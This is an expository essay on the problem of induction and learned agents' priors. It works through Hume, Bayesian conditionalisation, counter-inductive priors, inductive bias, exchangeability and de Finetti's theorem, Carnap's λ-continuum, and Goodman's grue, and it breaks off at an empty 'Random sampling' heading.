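# Can a Learned Agent's Prior Guarantee Inductive Generalisation?

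## Priors, updating and what would count as a guarantee

Inductive inference is reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones. A doctor reasons inductively when she expects a drug to work on the next patient because it worked on the last thousand, and a spam filter does much the same when it sorts today's mail by patterns in last year's. The conclusion goes beyond the evidence, so whoever draws it must be relying on something besides the evidence. Bayesians represent a learner's opinions as probabilities, and they represent this additional element as the learner's prior, the probabilities it assigns before it sees the evidence.

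A learned agent is a system, now usually a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. It generalises when it succeeds on cases outside those examples, which is harder than doing well on the examples themselves. It is far from obvious that anything in the agent's prior could guarantee this success. Philosophers studied a version of this problem long before computers existed, and we start with their version because it is simpler.

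### Hume's problem

The classic statement of the problem is from 1748, when the Scottish philosopher David Hume asked in *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding* why anyone expects the next loaf of bread to nourish. "Past loaves nourished" is a different proposition from "the next loaf will nourish". Hume accepted that people infer the second from the first, but he wanted to know what reasoning connects them, and he argued that only two kinds of reasoning could.

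Hume argued that induction cannot be justified by a proof like those in geometry, because a change in the course of nature involves no contradiction. Anyone can conceive of trees that flourish in December and decay in June. Nor can an argument from experience justify induction, since every such argument already assumes that the future will resemble the past, which is the point in dispute. The philosopher Leah Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction*, calls this assumption the Uniformity Principle and points to a possible way out. Hume's first argument rules out a proof that the next loaf of bread will nourish us, but it does not obviously rule out a proof that the loaf will very probably nourish us, and probability theory looks like the right tool for constructing one.

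### How a prior fixes every later prediction

Suppose an agent observes a sequence of ravens, each black or white, and considers two hypotheses: that every raven is black, and that each raven's colour is random, like the toss of a fair coin. It gives each hypothesis a prior probability of 1/2. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability that the evidence would have if the hypothesis were true. After two black ravens, the likelihood is 1 for "all black" and 1/4 for "coin toss".

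Conditionalisation is the rule for updating: the agent takes as its new probabilities the old ones conditional on the evidence. Bayes's theorem gives the calculation for a hypothesis H and evidence E:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here "all black" rises from 1/2 to 4/5 and "coin toss" falls to 1/5. The predictive probability of a black raven is the probability the agent gives to the next raven being black, given the observations so far. The agent calculates it by averaging the two hypotheses' forecasts, weighted by their new probabilities: 4/5 × 1 + 1/5 × 1/2 = 9/10.

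That looks like learning from experience, and in a sense it is. But the same 9/10 comes out with no mention of hypotheses at all. Before any raven appears, the agent's prior already gives the sequence 11 a probability of 5/8 and the sequence 111 a probability of 9/16, and

P(next is black | 11) = P(111) / P(11) = (9/16) / (5/8) = 9/10

A Bayesian agent's prediction is a ratio of two prior probabilities. Neth (2026) illustrates this with two emeralds in *Gruesome predictions* and finds "something a bit alien" in it. People tend to think they look at the evidence and then make up their minds, whereas a Bayesian agent's prior already determines what it will conclude from any evidence it could meet.

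A prior determines how an agent updates on evidence, as well as its opening estimate. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Inductive Bias* describes an urn of ten balls, red and white, drawn without replacement. One agent believes that the urn holds five of each colour. Another believes that a random process picked a number between 0 and 1 and then coloured each ball red with that probability. Before the first draw, both agents give each ball a 1/2 chance of being red. After three red balls, the first agent gives red 2/7, because two of the seven balls left are red, while the second gives it 4/5. Their predictions differ because their priors gave different probabilities to sequences of draws, even though they gave the same probability to each draw taken alone. Yudkowsky's follow-up, *Priors as Mathematical Objects*, explains that the whole prior for ten draws is a table of 1,024 probabilities, one for each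 sequence. Any prediction about those draws is one sum of entries divided by another.

### The counter-inductive ravens

If we replace the hypothesis "all black" in the two-raven example with "two black ravens, then a white one" and change nothing else, the likelihoods after two black ravens are still 1 and 1/4, and the updated probabilities are still 4/5 and 1/5. But the predictive probability that the next raven is black is now 1/10.

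Schwarz, in *The subjective Bayesian answer to the problem of induction*, tells the story with a hundred. His agent starts out highly confident, for no reason, that it will see 100 black ravens followed by a white one. It sees 100 black ravens, conditionalises, and becomes confident that the next will be white. Its probabilities obey the axioms and it updated exactly as the rule prescribes. To expect a black raven it would have needed a prior that gave 101 black ravens more probability than 100 black ones and a white one, and the axioms do not require that. (Nor would an even-handed start have helped: an agent that gives every sequence of colours the same probability stays at 1/2 whatever it sees.)

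Accumulating evidence does not favour one hypothesis over another if both entail it. *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (2026) sets out the familiar Bayesian argument that evidence raises the probability of a hypothesis consistent with it, most clearly when the hypothesis entails the evidence. The likelihood is then 1, and Bayes's theorem reduces to P(H | E) = P(H) / P(E). The argument is correct, but "all ravens are black" and "100 black, then white" both entail the 100 black ravens. Conditionalising on them multiplies both probabilities by 1/P(E), so the ratio between the two is the same as it was in the prior.

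If the 101st raven is black, Schwarz's agent is wrong about that raven but may still expect the next one to be white. Suppose a rule gives black a probability of 1/(n + 2) after n black ravens and no white ones. A reader of Yudkowsky's follow-up posted a few lines of code for this rule. Any rule that gives a probability to each next colour yields a coherent prior over sequences, because one can multiply the probabilities along each sequence. An agent with this prior who has seen only black ravens conditionalises perfectly, yet grows surer with each one that the next will be white. After a hundred black ravens, it gives black a probability of less than 1%.

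Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with such an agent. Schwarz holds that it is irrational, and that the problem of induction is to explain why. He suspects that Brian Skyrms, his main opponent, would call it irrational only from the standpoint of people with different priors, and he regards that answer as giving in to the sceptic. Colin Howson, whose view Henderson reports, compared induction to deductive logic. He held that an inductive inference is justified if it is sound given its premises, and that the prior supplies the premise. *From Hume to Jaynes* (2025) takes a similar view and describes Bayesian updating as "a consistency theorem". Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, calls this relative kind of justification the establishment view among Bayesians, while noting that it has critics. Schwarz seems right that coherence cannot explain why the agent is irrational.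 But even if he found a further norm of rationality that the counter-inductive agent violated, that norm would not guarantee that the next raven will be black, and neither does conditionalisation alone.

### Inductive bias

Computer scientists encountered the same problem. In 1980 Tom Mitchell considered a program that keeps every generalisation consistent with its training examples. These generalisations disagree about new cases, and the data cannot settle which is right because all of them fit, so the program needs some other way to choose. Mitchell called this bias and defined it, as Gordon and desJardins quote him, as any basis for choosing one generalisation over another "other than strict consistency with the instances". *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) notes the close parallel with Hume and lists what Mitchell thought might serve as bias: knowledge of the domain or of the data's source,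 analogy with earlier lessons, and a preference for simplicity. According to Yudkowsky, Mitchell's later textbook defines a learner's bias as whatever must be added to the data for the learner's outputs to follow deductively.

Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one continuation of the data to another that fits the data equally well. In a Bayesian agent, it is the prior over sequences. The term "bias" is neutral here, since a learner needs some such preference to predict anything about the next raven.

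A bias may be a restriction, which excludes some hypotheses outright, or a preference, which keeps them all and weights them. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, illustrates the difference with curve fitting. A modeller who allows only straight lines and parabolas has imposed a restriction. Another allows powers of x up to the fifteenth, but adds to the measure of misfit a penalty,

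Σ γ^j × w_j², with γ > 1

where w_j is the coefficient of x^j. High powers cost more than low ones. If the points lie on a line, the fitted curve will be the line, yet a wigglier curve stays available should the data call for it. Read as a Bayesian would read it, the penalty is itself a prior, under which each coefficient probably lies near zero, and the more tightly the higher its power. The distinction is an old one in machine learning: *Technical Note: Bias and the Quantification of Stability* credits Rendell in 1986 with the terms "exclusive" and "preferential" bias.

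In terms of probability, a restriction gives the excluded hypotheses a prior of zero. *From Hume to Jaynes* cites Cromwell's Rule, which advises never giving an empirical hypothesis probability 0 or 1. Bayes's theorem multiplies the prior, so no evidence can raise a prior of zero, though evidence can overturn a preference. Wilson concludes that restrictions are unnecessary and arguably undesirable. However, evidence can only shift a preference between hypotheses that make different predictions about that evidence, and "all black" and "100 black, then white" make the same predictions for the first 100 ravens.

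### The two priors of a learned agent

A trained system has two starting points that are easy to confuse. One example is a phone keyboard that suggests the next word as its owner types.

Before a language model is trained on any text, its design already makes some patterns easier to learn than others. Part of this is restriction, since a model that takes only the last twenty words as input cannot learn a rule that depends on an earlier word. The rest is preference, since the model will learn some of the remaining rules more readily than others. The training procedure's prior is the weighting over functions that the architecture, initialisation and optimiser imply before any training data. The architecture is the layout of the network, the initialisation is the random setting of its weights (its adjustable numbers) at the start, and the optimiser is the algorithm that then adjusts them. Wilson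 explains that a probability distribution over weights induces a distribution over the functions the network computes, and that from a Bayesian point of view it is the distribution over functions that controls generalisation.

When a new owner first types "happy", the trained keyboard suggests "birthday". The owner has written nothing else yet, so this expectation comes from other people's messages. It reflects the trained model's prior, which is what the model expects at the start of a task, before it has seen evidence in its input. An owner writing about a colleague named Happy Singh will get a poor suggestion, at least until the surname has appeared once or twice in the text. Machine-learning researchers call this kind of adaptation to the input, without any change to the weights, in-context learning. Whether it amounts to conditionalisation is a separate question.

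Training combines the first of these priors with data to produce the second. *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2011) formalises this idea. Its learner draws many tasks from an environment of related tasks and searches for a set of hypotheses that contains good solutions to many of them. It thereby learns from data a bias that an expert would otherwise have supplied. This relocates Hume's problem but does not solve it, because Baxter's assurance about a new task covers only tasks from the same environment, and the learner needed a bias already in order to learn another.

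### What "guarantee" can mean

When someone claims that a learner provably generalises, most of the content lies in what the proof assumes.

The strongest guarantee would be success in every possible world. Sterkenburg defines a predictor as successful on an infinite binary sequence if, as observations accumulate, the probability it gives to the symbol that actually comes next approaches 1. The strongest guarantee would cover every possible sequence of ravens and assume nothing about the world. A weaker one would cover every sequence in some large class, such as those a computer program could generate, but it would apply only if the actual sequence of ravens belonged to that class.

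A Bayesian agent may instead be assured of success with probability 1 under its own prior, meaning that the prior gives probability 1 to the set of sequences on which its predictions are eventually correct. (This is weaker than "always", since a fair coin could land heads for ever, although the probability of that is zero.) The assurance assumes the prior itself, because the same prior both generates the predictions and determines how much weight the failures get. The counter-inductive agent can have this assurance too. If it is fully certain that 100 black ravens will be followed only by white ones, it is also certain, before looking, that all its predictions will be correct. A claim about real ravens requires a further assumption, typically realisability, which means that the true process is among the hypotheses to which the prior gives positive weight.

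Learning theorists more often promise success with high probability if the data come from one fixed source. In the simplest version, the training cases and the new cases are independent draws from the same source. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ for some small δ, the learner's average loss on new cases exceeds its average loss on the training cases by no more than a stated margin. The version Wilson gives includes a prior, but the prior only sets the margin, which is wider for hypotheses of low prior weight, and the bound holds even if the prior leaves out the truth. The theorist need know only that the source exists and does not change. This condition is the Uniformity Principle again, in a form precise enough to use in a proof, and it fails if ravens turn white after the hundredth. Henderson cites Ian Hacking's distinction, drawn for an older theorem about samples, between a method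 that is "usually right" and a conclusion that is credible on each occasion of use. A bound that holds with high probability supports only the claim that the method is usually right.

The remaining kind of guarantee is comparative, namely that a predictor's loss will be close to that of the best rival in a class. Sterkenburg measures the loss on each prediction as −log p, where p is the probability the predictor gave to what then happened. With logarithms to base 2, a predictor that gives black 0.9 loses about 0.15 when a raven is black and about 3.3 when it is white. A predictor that always gives each colour 1/2 loses 1 either way. Over 100 black ravens the totals are about 15 and 100. Regret is the extra loss a predictor incurs relative to a rival on the same data, so the second predictor's regret is about 85. A comparative guarantee limits regret against every rival in the class, on every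 sequence, without any assumption about how the data are generated. It does require a specified class of rivals, and if they all predict badly, a predictor can do almost as well as the best of them and still predict badly. Sterkenburg traces the hope behind such results to Hans Reichenbach, who accepted that nobody can show that induction must succeed and tried to show that it succeeds if any method does.

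A good track record is not a guarantee in any of these senses. It may be the best evidence available about a system, but treating it as a guarantee about the next case assumes that the next case resembles the earlier ones. A keyboard's record of guessing right nine times in ten last year supports a forecast for this year only on the assumption that its owner, and the people its owner writes to, keep writing in much the same way.

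## Symmetric priors that learn and symmetric priors that do not

An agent that knows nothing about ravens can treat every possibility alike in more than one way, because there is more than one way to list the possibilities. A prior that is uniform over one list is uneven over another. A prior is symmetric if it stays the same under some relabelling or reordering of the possibilities, so calling it symmetric is not very informative unless we specify which one. Two priors for the same ravens can both be symmetric even though an agent with one learns from every bird and an agent with the other learns nothing from any number of them.

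### Equal sequences or equal frequencies

Suppose the agent gives every sequence of black and white ravens the same probability. There are 2^(n+1) sequences of n + 1 ravens, so each gets 1/2^(n+1). Whatever colours the first n ravens had, exactly two of these sequences begin that way, one continuing with black and the other with white. So

P(next is black | first n) = (1/2^(n+1)) / (2/2^(n+1)) = 1/2

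The first n colours cancel out of the calculation, so the agent's probability that the next raven is black stays at 1/2 after ten black ravens, or ten million. Neth credits this observation to the logician George Boole, who made it in 1854, and adds that the same idea, applied to learning algorithms, underlies the no-free-lunch theorems of machine learning. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap found the prior intuitively plausible but rejected it because it makes learning from experience impossible.

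Carnap's alternative was to treat frequencies alike. Among N ravens there may be 0, 1, 2 or any number up to N black ones. The agent gives each of these N + 1 counts the same probability, then divides each count's share equally among the sequences that have that count. Psillos and Stergiou, in *Probability and induction*, work through the case of three individuals. Each count gets 1/4. Only one sequence has three black ravens, so it keeps the whole 1/4, but three sequences have two black ravens and a white one, and they get 1/12 each. After two black ravens, the probability that the third is black is

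(1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12) = 3/4

In general, if k of the first n ravens are black, the next is black with probability (k + 1)/(n + 2), which is Laplace's rule of succession. Pierre-Simon Laplace derived it differently in 1774, by treating the proportion of successes as unknown and giving equal weight to every value between 0 and 1. After ten black ravens in a row, the rule gives a probability of 11/12 that the next is black, while the first prior still gives 1/2.

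Each prior looks biased when judged by what the other treats as equally probable. Of the 1,024 possible sequences of ten ravens, each black or not, 252 contain exactly five black birds and only one contains ten. An agent that gives every sequence equal probability therefore initially gives five black ravens a probability of about 25% and ten about 0.1%. An agent that gives every frequency equal probability assigns 1/11 to both, which makes ten black ravens 252 times as probable as any particular sequence with five. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* calls this a bias towards the "uniformity of the world", and reports that Carnap offered it as a replacement for the metaphysical principle that nature is uniform.

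The agent that expected a white raven after a hundred black ones lacked this bias. Under Laplace's rule, a sequence of 101 black ravens has a prior probability of 1/102. The count "100 black, one white" also has a prior probability of 1/102, but this is split equally among the 101 positions the white raven could take. So after a hundred black ravens, the agent favours another black one by 101 to 1.

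### Exchangeability and de Finetti's theorem

Both priors have a weaker symmetry, exchangeability, which means that the order of observations does not affect their joint probability. Any two sequences of ravens of the same length are therefore equally probable if they contain the same number of black birds.

Carnap required exchangeability of every acceptable inductive logic. If the evidence concerns only ravens a and b, he argued, it gives no reason to expect black of raven c more than of raven d, and logic should not discriminate between individuals. Subjective Bayesians, who let rational agents differ in their priors, regard exchangeability as an assumption that suits some kinds of data. They seem to have the better of this, because the assumption has a cost. Neth imagines emeralds that alternate: green, blue, green, blue. After five such pairs, Laplace's rule gives green 6/12, and after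 five hundred pairs it still gives 1/2. An agent with an exchangeable prior uses only the counts, so it cannot pick up the pattern. (Exchangeability also depends on how the agent describes the data, which is where Nelson Goodman's invented colour "grue" causes trouble.)

What the assumption buys is a theorem, which the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved around 1930. Suppose that the observations could continue for ever and that every finite stretch of them is exchangeable. Then the agent gives probability 1 to the relative frequency of black ravens settling down to some limit, which we can call θ. And if μ is the agent's probability distribution for θ, then

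P(k black among n) = ∫ C(n, k) θ^k (1 − θ)^(n−k) dμ(θ)

where C(n, k) is the number of orders in which k black ravens can occur among n, and the integral runs from 0 to 1. The expression after C(n, k) is the probability that a coin with bias θ yields one particular sequence of k heads and n − k tails. So the agent's opinions match those of someone who thinks that each raven's colour comes from the toss of a biased coin and who is unsure of the bias. Statisticians call μ the mixing distribution.

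For Laplace's rule, μ is spread evenly from 0 to 1, whereas for the prior that treats all sequences alike, μ puts its whole weight on θ = 1/2. An agent who holds the second prior is certain that ravens behave like tosses of a fair coin, even though that prior looked like an expression of ignorance.

The theorem also answers the economist John Maynard Keynes's objection that Laplace's rule is inconsistent with its own premises. As Psillos and Stergiou report, he complained that the derivation starts by supposing the probability of an event to be unknown, with all values from 0 to 1 equally likely, and ends by declaring that before any observations it is 1/2. The unknown probability is θ, whereas 1/2 is the average of θ under μ, which is the agent's predictive probability for the first raven.

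Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, go further and say that de Finetti's theorem solves Hume's problem. The theorem does explain why an agent with an exchangeable prior will typically expect the future to resemble the past. But the agent's certainty that a limiting frequency exists comes from its prior. Hume could still ask why anyone should think that ravens are exchangeable, which the theorem does not explain.

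### What one case can teach

De Finetti's theorem makes it possible to say exactly when a single observation changes an agent's expectations. The probability that the first raven is black is the average of θ, written E[θ]. The probability that the first two are both black is the average of θ². The variance of θ, Var(θ), equals E[θ²] − E[θ]². So, provided that E[θ] is above zero,

P(second black | first black) = E[θ²] / E[θ] = E[θ] + Var(θ) / E[θ]

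The first term on the right is what the agent expected before seeing anything, and the second is what it learned. The variance measures how unsure the agent is about the rate. It cannot be negative, and it is zero only if the agent is certain of one value. Under Laplace's rule the mean is 1/2 and the variance 1/12, so the first black raven raises the probability of a second from 1/2 to 2/3. An agent certain that θ is 1/2 stays at 1/2, and one certain that θ is 9/10 stays at 9/10. An agent with an infinitely exchangeable prior must be uncertain about the underlying rate to learn from one case.

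The same calculation applies at every later stage, with the agent's current opinion about θ in place of the original one. After ten black ravens, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 11/12 that the next raven is black. An eleventh black raven raises this by only 1/156, because little uncertainty about θ remains.

So symmetry with respect to order guarantees only that a black raven never makes the next one less likely to be black. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits this result to Humburg and Gaifman in 1971 and notes that it falls short of the positive instantial relevance Carnap wanted. Under that principle, each case makes further cases of the same kind more probable. The philosopher Wesley Salmon objected that it conflicts with another intuitive principle, which he named after Hume, that all distinct events are independent. In *Let’s Reappraise Carnapian Inductive Logic!*,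 Groves (2015) agrees that the two conflict when written as axioms, but sides with Carnap's co-worker John Kemeny, who replied that an inductive logic need not adopt both.

Kemeny's reply seems sufficient. If Hume's principle means only that every combination of colours is possible, Laplace's rule satisfies it, since the rule gives every finite sequence positive probability. If it means that one raven's colour is probabilistically irrelevant to another's, it rules out learning, so accepting it already concedes the sceptic's position.

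### Draws from an urn

De Finetti's theorem requires a sequence that could go on for ever. Yudkowsky's urn of ten balls, drawn without replacement, shows why this condition matters. One agent is certain that the urn holds five balls of each colour, and another is unsure of the rate of red. We can add a third, who believes that a separate fair coin toss decided each ball's colour. All three have exchangeable priors. The table gives the probability each agent assigns to red on the next draw if every ball so far has been red.

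| Red balls drawn | Five of each colour | Unknown rate | Coin toss for each ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 4/9 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 2/7 | 4/5 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 0 | 6/7 | 1/2 |

The first agent expects red less and less as it sees more red. Its prior is exchangeable because it gives each of the 252 possible orders of five red and five white balls the same probability. The result of the last subsection does not apply to it because its ten draws cannot be the start of a longer exchangeable sequence. Intuitively, this is because the urn is empty after ten draws.

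The arithmetic shows where the difference enters. For any exchangeable pair of draws,

P(second red | first red) = P(red) + Cov / P(red)

where Cov, the covariance, is the probability that both draws are red minus P(red)². In an infinitely exchangeable sequence the covariance equals Var(θ) and so cannot be negative. For the urn with five balls of each colour it is 2/9 − 1/4 = −1/36, and the formula gives 1/2 − 1/18 = 4/9, as in the table. This agent is reasoning perfectly well, since red balls really do run out. If it is wrong about how someone filled the urn, though, it will learn in the wrong direction while conditionalising without error.

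The effect fades as the population grows. Persi Diaconis and David Freedman showed in 1980 that if k observations with two possible outcomes belong to a longer exchangeable sequence of n, the agent's probabilities for them are within 4k/n of some mixture of coin tosses, using a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions. For two draws, the bound is 0.8 with ten balls, which is too loose to be useful, but 0.0008 with 10,000. If half of those 10,000 balls are red, drawing a red one lowers the probability that the next is red only from 0.5 to about 0.49995. Wagenmakers and colleagues conclude that infinite sequences are a useful fiction, and this seems right for samples that are small relative to the population.

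### Convergence to the observed frequency

An agent may learn something from each case and still not learn enough to generalise with confidence. Suppose its mixing distribution gives θ = 0.4 and θ = 0.6 a probability of 1/2 each. Seeing one black raven raises its probability that the next will be black from 0.5 to 0.52, but no number of black ravens will raise it above 0.6.

The predictive probability converges to the observed frequency if the prior is infinitely exchangeable and the mixing distribution gives some weight to every interval of values of the rate θ, however narrow. The gap between the agent's prediction and the proportion of black ravens so far then shrinks towards zero as observations accumulate.

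This holds for every sequence of ravens, with no assumption about what produces their colours. It can be so general because it guarantees only that the agent's prediction comes to match the past frequency, and whether that helps with the next raven depends on the sequence. When the colours alternate, the prediction and the observed frequency both converge to 1/2, though anyone who noticed the alternation could have predicted every later bird. When a hundred black ravens are followed only by white ones, Laplace's rule still gives black a probability of 1/2 after a hundred white birds.

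### Carnap's continuum

Carnap soon came to think that Laplace's rule was one inductive method among infinitely many. In 1952 he arranged them in a continuum with a single parameter, λ, which can take any value from zero upwards. For two outcomes, after k successes in n trials, the probability of another success is

(k + λ/2) / (n + λ)

The formula is a weighted average of the observed frequency k/n and the initial value 1/2, with weights n/(n + λ) and λ/(n + λ). The agent predicts as though it had begun with λ imaginary observations, half of them successes.

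| λ | Probability after ten successes | Unbroken successes needed to reach 11/12 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 11/12, or about 0.917 | 10 |
| 2,000 | 1,010/2,010, or about 0.502 | 10,000 |
| infinite | 1/2 | no number is enough |

When λ is 2, the method is Laplace's rule, and when λ is infinite, it is the prior that gives every sequence the same probability. With λ at 2,000, the agent eventually learns, but it needs a thousand times as much evidence as it would under Laplace's rule. In de Finetti's terms, the variance of the mixing distribution is 1/(4(λ + 1)), so an agent with a larger λ starts out more confident that the rate is close to 1/2.

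At the other extreme, λ = 0 gives the "straight rule", which uses the observed frequency as the probability for the next case. Carnap thought this unacceptable for small samples because the agent becomes certain of the next raven's colour after seeing only one. As λ shrinks towards zero, the mixing distribution concentrates near 0 and 1, until the agent is sure in advance that all ravens have the same colour but doesn't know which colour it is.

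In 1952 Carnap compared choosing λ to replacing a saw or a car that no longer serves its purpose. He later preferred to choose it on theoretical grounds. Psillos and Stergiou conclude that the search for a single inductive logic fails at this point, because nothing singles out one rational relation between evidence and prediction. But on Groves's reading, Carnap always held that adopting an inductive logic is a practical decision, and so never had the aim that his critics say he abandoned.

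Whoever is right about Carnap, λ cannot come from the ravens the agent is about to observe. A person who chooses the λ that has worked best so far already assumes that it will keep working.

The formula can look arbitrary, but one argument derives it from a judgement about relevance. W. E. Johnson, a British philosopher who had formulated exchangeability before Carnap, proved the result in the 1920s, and the journal *Mind* published it in 1932, after his death. Suppose that ravens can be black, white or grey. Johnson's sufficientness postulate states that the probability of black on the next raven depends only on how many ravens the agent has seen and how many of them were black. How the rest divide between white and grey makes no difference. If there are at least three possible outcomes, and an infinitely exchangeable prior gives every finite sequence some probability, the postulate leaves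 only two options. Either the observations are independent and the agent never learns, or the probability of outcome j is

(n_j + k_j) / (n + k)

where n_j is the number of times j has occurred, the k_j are positive constants and k is their sum. When the constants are equal, this is Carnap's continuum, with k in the role of λ.

Johnson's proof does not cover the case where ravens can only be black or white. With two colours, the number of black ravens in a sample of a given size fixes the number of white ones, so the postulate adds nothing to exchangeability, and Carnap's formula remains an extra assumption.

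### Laws without exceptions

People who have seen nothing but black ravens often conclude that all ravens are black. An agent that follows Laplace's rule can never come to believe this if the supply of ravens is endless. After n black ravens, it assigns probability (n + 1)/(n + m + 1) to the next m all being black, which falls towards zero as m grows. After ten black ravens, it gives only an even chance that the next eleven will all be black. In the nineteenth century, Augustus De Morgan pointed out that if a hundred instances have all conformed and a thousand remain, the rule gives odds of 1,000 to 101 against all the rest conforming.

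The reason is that "all ravens are black" requires θ to be exactly 1, and a mixing distribution spread smoothly from 0 to 1 gives no weight to any single point. The law starts with a probability of zero, and conditionalisation cannot raise it. The same is true of Carnap's continuum for every λ greater than zero. Carnap answered that confirming a law amounts to confirming its next instance, which may be enough for someone who only has to predict the colour of the next raven. The geophysicist and statistician Harold Jeffreys, however, wrote that the low confidence Laplace's rule gives "does not correspond to my state of belief or anybody else's".

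A simple repair is to give the law a positive prior probability, as the British scientist J. B. S. Haldane did in 1932. In the version that Wagenmakers and colleagues present, the law gets a prior probability of 1/2 and Laplace's even spread over θ gets the other half. After ten black ravens, the law's probability is 11/12 and the probability that the next raven is black is 143/144. The chance of an exception is therefore 1/144, compared with 1/12 under Laplace's spread alone, and it shrinks roughly as the inverse square of the number of cases.

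The Finnish philosopher Jaakko Hintikka and others made a more systematic repair in the 1960s and 1970s by weakening Johnson's postulate. Under the original postulate, if none of the first ten ravens was grey, the probability that the next one is grey is the same whether those ten were all black or five black and five white. That is hard to accept, since ten birds of one colour suggest that ravens do not vary in colour, while a mixed ten suggest that they do. Hintikka allowed the prediction to depend also on how many different colours have appeared so far. The resulting prior is a mixture that gives some weight to each hypothesis on which ravens have only one colour, some to each pair of colours, and some to all three. As long as every observed raven is black, the law that all ravens are black has a positive and growing probability. The first white raven reduces this probability to zero,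 but "every raven is black or white" remains possible, and further black and white birds support it.

With only two colours, the arrangement gives some weight to "all black", some to "all white" and the rest to a spread of intermediate rates. If the shares are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, seeing ten black ravens raises the probability of "all black" to 11/13, or about 85%. The agent has to choose these shares before it sees any ravens. If it gives "all black" no weight, as Laplace's rule does, then seeing enough black ravens can make it almost certain that the next one will be black, but its probability for "all black" will stay at zero however many it sees.

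## Choosing among symmetries: grue and the description of the data

The predictions of an agent with an exchangeable prior depend on what it counts. In 1955 the American philosopher Nelson Goodman turned this into a puzzle, the "new riddle of induction", by inventing two colour words. An agent that counts by these words can make the opposite prediction from the same evidence.

### Grue and bleen

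Suppose an agent looks at emeralds one after another, each green or blue, and numbers them as it goes. For a fixed number k, an emerald is grue if it is one of the first k and green, or comes later and is blue. It is bleen if it is one of the first k and blue, or comes later and is green. Which word applies depends on both the emerald's colour and its place in the sequence, and no emerald changes colour.

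Let k be 100, and suppose the first 100 emeralds are green. They are then also grue, so "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" both entail what the agent has seen, but they predict different colours for emerald 101. The same difficulty arose in the raven example with "100 black, then white", but that hypothesis at least looked more complicated than "all black", whereas "all emeralds are grue" is as short as "all emeralds are green".

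Neth works through the smallest case, with two emeralds and k = 1. Two agents use Carnap's prior, which gives every frequency equal probability, but one applies it to green emeralds and the other to grue ones.

| Colours | In Goodman's words | Equal shares for green counts | Equal shares for grue counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GG | grue, bleen | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| GB | grue, grue | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| BG | bleen, bleen | 1/6 | 1/3 |
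| BB | bleen, grue | 1/3 | 1/6 |

Both agents think the first emerald is as likely to be green as blue. If it is green, only GG and GB remain. The first agent's probability that the second emerald is also green is then (1/3) / (1/3 + 1/6) = 2/3, while the second agent's is (1/6) / (1/6 + 1/3) = 1/3. The second agent has also learned from experience, because after seeing one grue emerald it gives a probability of 2/3 to the second being grue.

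With a larger k the disagreement becomes extreme. If k is 100 and an agent applies Laplace's rule to grue, then after 100 green emeralds it assigns probability 101/102 to the next one being blue. If the later emeralds are green, it counts them as bleen, and it must see 100 of them before it assigns probability 1/2 to the next one being green.

### Why symmetry cannot choose between them

Exchangeability does not exclude the second agent when there are only two emeralds, because that agent gives GB and BG the same probability. Neth points out that the agent's prior even has a sensible interpretation, in which the emeralds come from an urn of two and the agent is 2/3 confident that the urn holds one of each colour.

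With three emeralds, the agent that counts grue emeralds no longer has a prior that is exchangeable in green. It assigns probability 1/4 to each count of grue emeralds from zero to three. All three emeralds are grue only in the sequence GBB, so GBB gets the whole 1/4. In BBG only the second emerald is grue, and two other sequences also have exactly one grue emerald, so BBG gets 1/12. But GBB and BBG each contain one green emerald, so exchangeability in green would require them to be equally probable.

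However, the other agent fails the corresponding test, because its prior is not exchangeable in grue. It gives GGG probability 1/4 and BBG 1/12, although each sequence contains one grue emerald and two bleen ones. Swapping green and blue from the second emerald onwards turns each prior into the other, and the definition of exchangeability does not mention colour.

An agent might try to respect both symmetries at once. Exchangeability in grue makes GGG as probable as BBG, and exchangeability in green makes BBG as probable as GBB, so GGG and GBB are equally probable. GGB and GBG are too, since each has two green emeralds. Adding these up, the opening GG is as probable as the opening GB. The same reasoning with the colours reversed makes BB as probable as BG, so all four openings have probability 1/4, and the first emerald tells the agent nothing about the second. If the sequence could go on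 for ever, the formula for learning from one case then implies that the agent is certain of a rate of 1/2 and will never learn anything. (For a larger k, the argument works with the first emerald and two that come after the switch.)

We can now set out the argument that symmetry alone cannot choose:

1. Exchangeability is a condition on sequences of labels, so an agent has to choose labels before applying it.
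2. Colour labels and grue labels carry the same information, because each sequence of one kind corresponds to exactly one sequence of the other.
3. If ignorance about the order of the emeralds is a reason for exchangeability in green, it is equally a reason for exchangeability in grue.
4. An agent that accepts both, for a sequence that could go on for ever, cannot learn.
5. An agent that accepts only one needs a reason to prefer its labels, and the symmetry cannot supply the reason, since it has the same form in both cases.

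To the natural objection that grue is a defective label because its definition mentions position, Goodman replied that whether a definition mentions position depends on which labels one starts with. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if among the first k, bleen if later". The better replies either deny the third premise or accept the conclusion and look for a reason elsewhere.

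### Leaving the choice to the agent

Subjective Bayesians can accept the conclusion. As Neth reports, Skyrms argued in 1994 that different kinds of exchangeability express different judgements about how to reason inductively, and that there is no objective way to choose between them. On this view, people who count grue emeralds judge differently from us without being mistaken.

This is consistent, but it leaves the subjectivist with little to say to an agent that expects a blue emerald after a hundred green ones. Schwarz complained about this concession to the sceptic. Groves thinks Schwarz asks too much. He agrees that Carnap's inductive logic cannot justify an assumption about which labels to extrapolate, but says that we can use it to state such assumptions precisely and that no other intellectual endeavour has justified them either. This is a fair defence of Carnap, who never promised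 a justification, but it does not provide a guarantee.

In *Grades of Inductive Skepticism*, Skyrms (2014) argues that inductive scepticism comes in grades and that there is not much to say about the complete kind, which grants nothing. The subjectivist can answer milder doubts. A sceptic who accepts that an endless sequence of observations is exchangeable with respect to green, and who rules out no range of rates, has already conceded that predictions will track the observed frequency of green.

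### Random sampling

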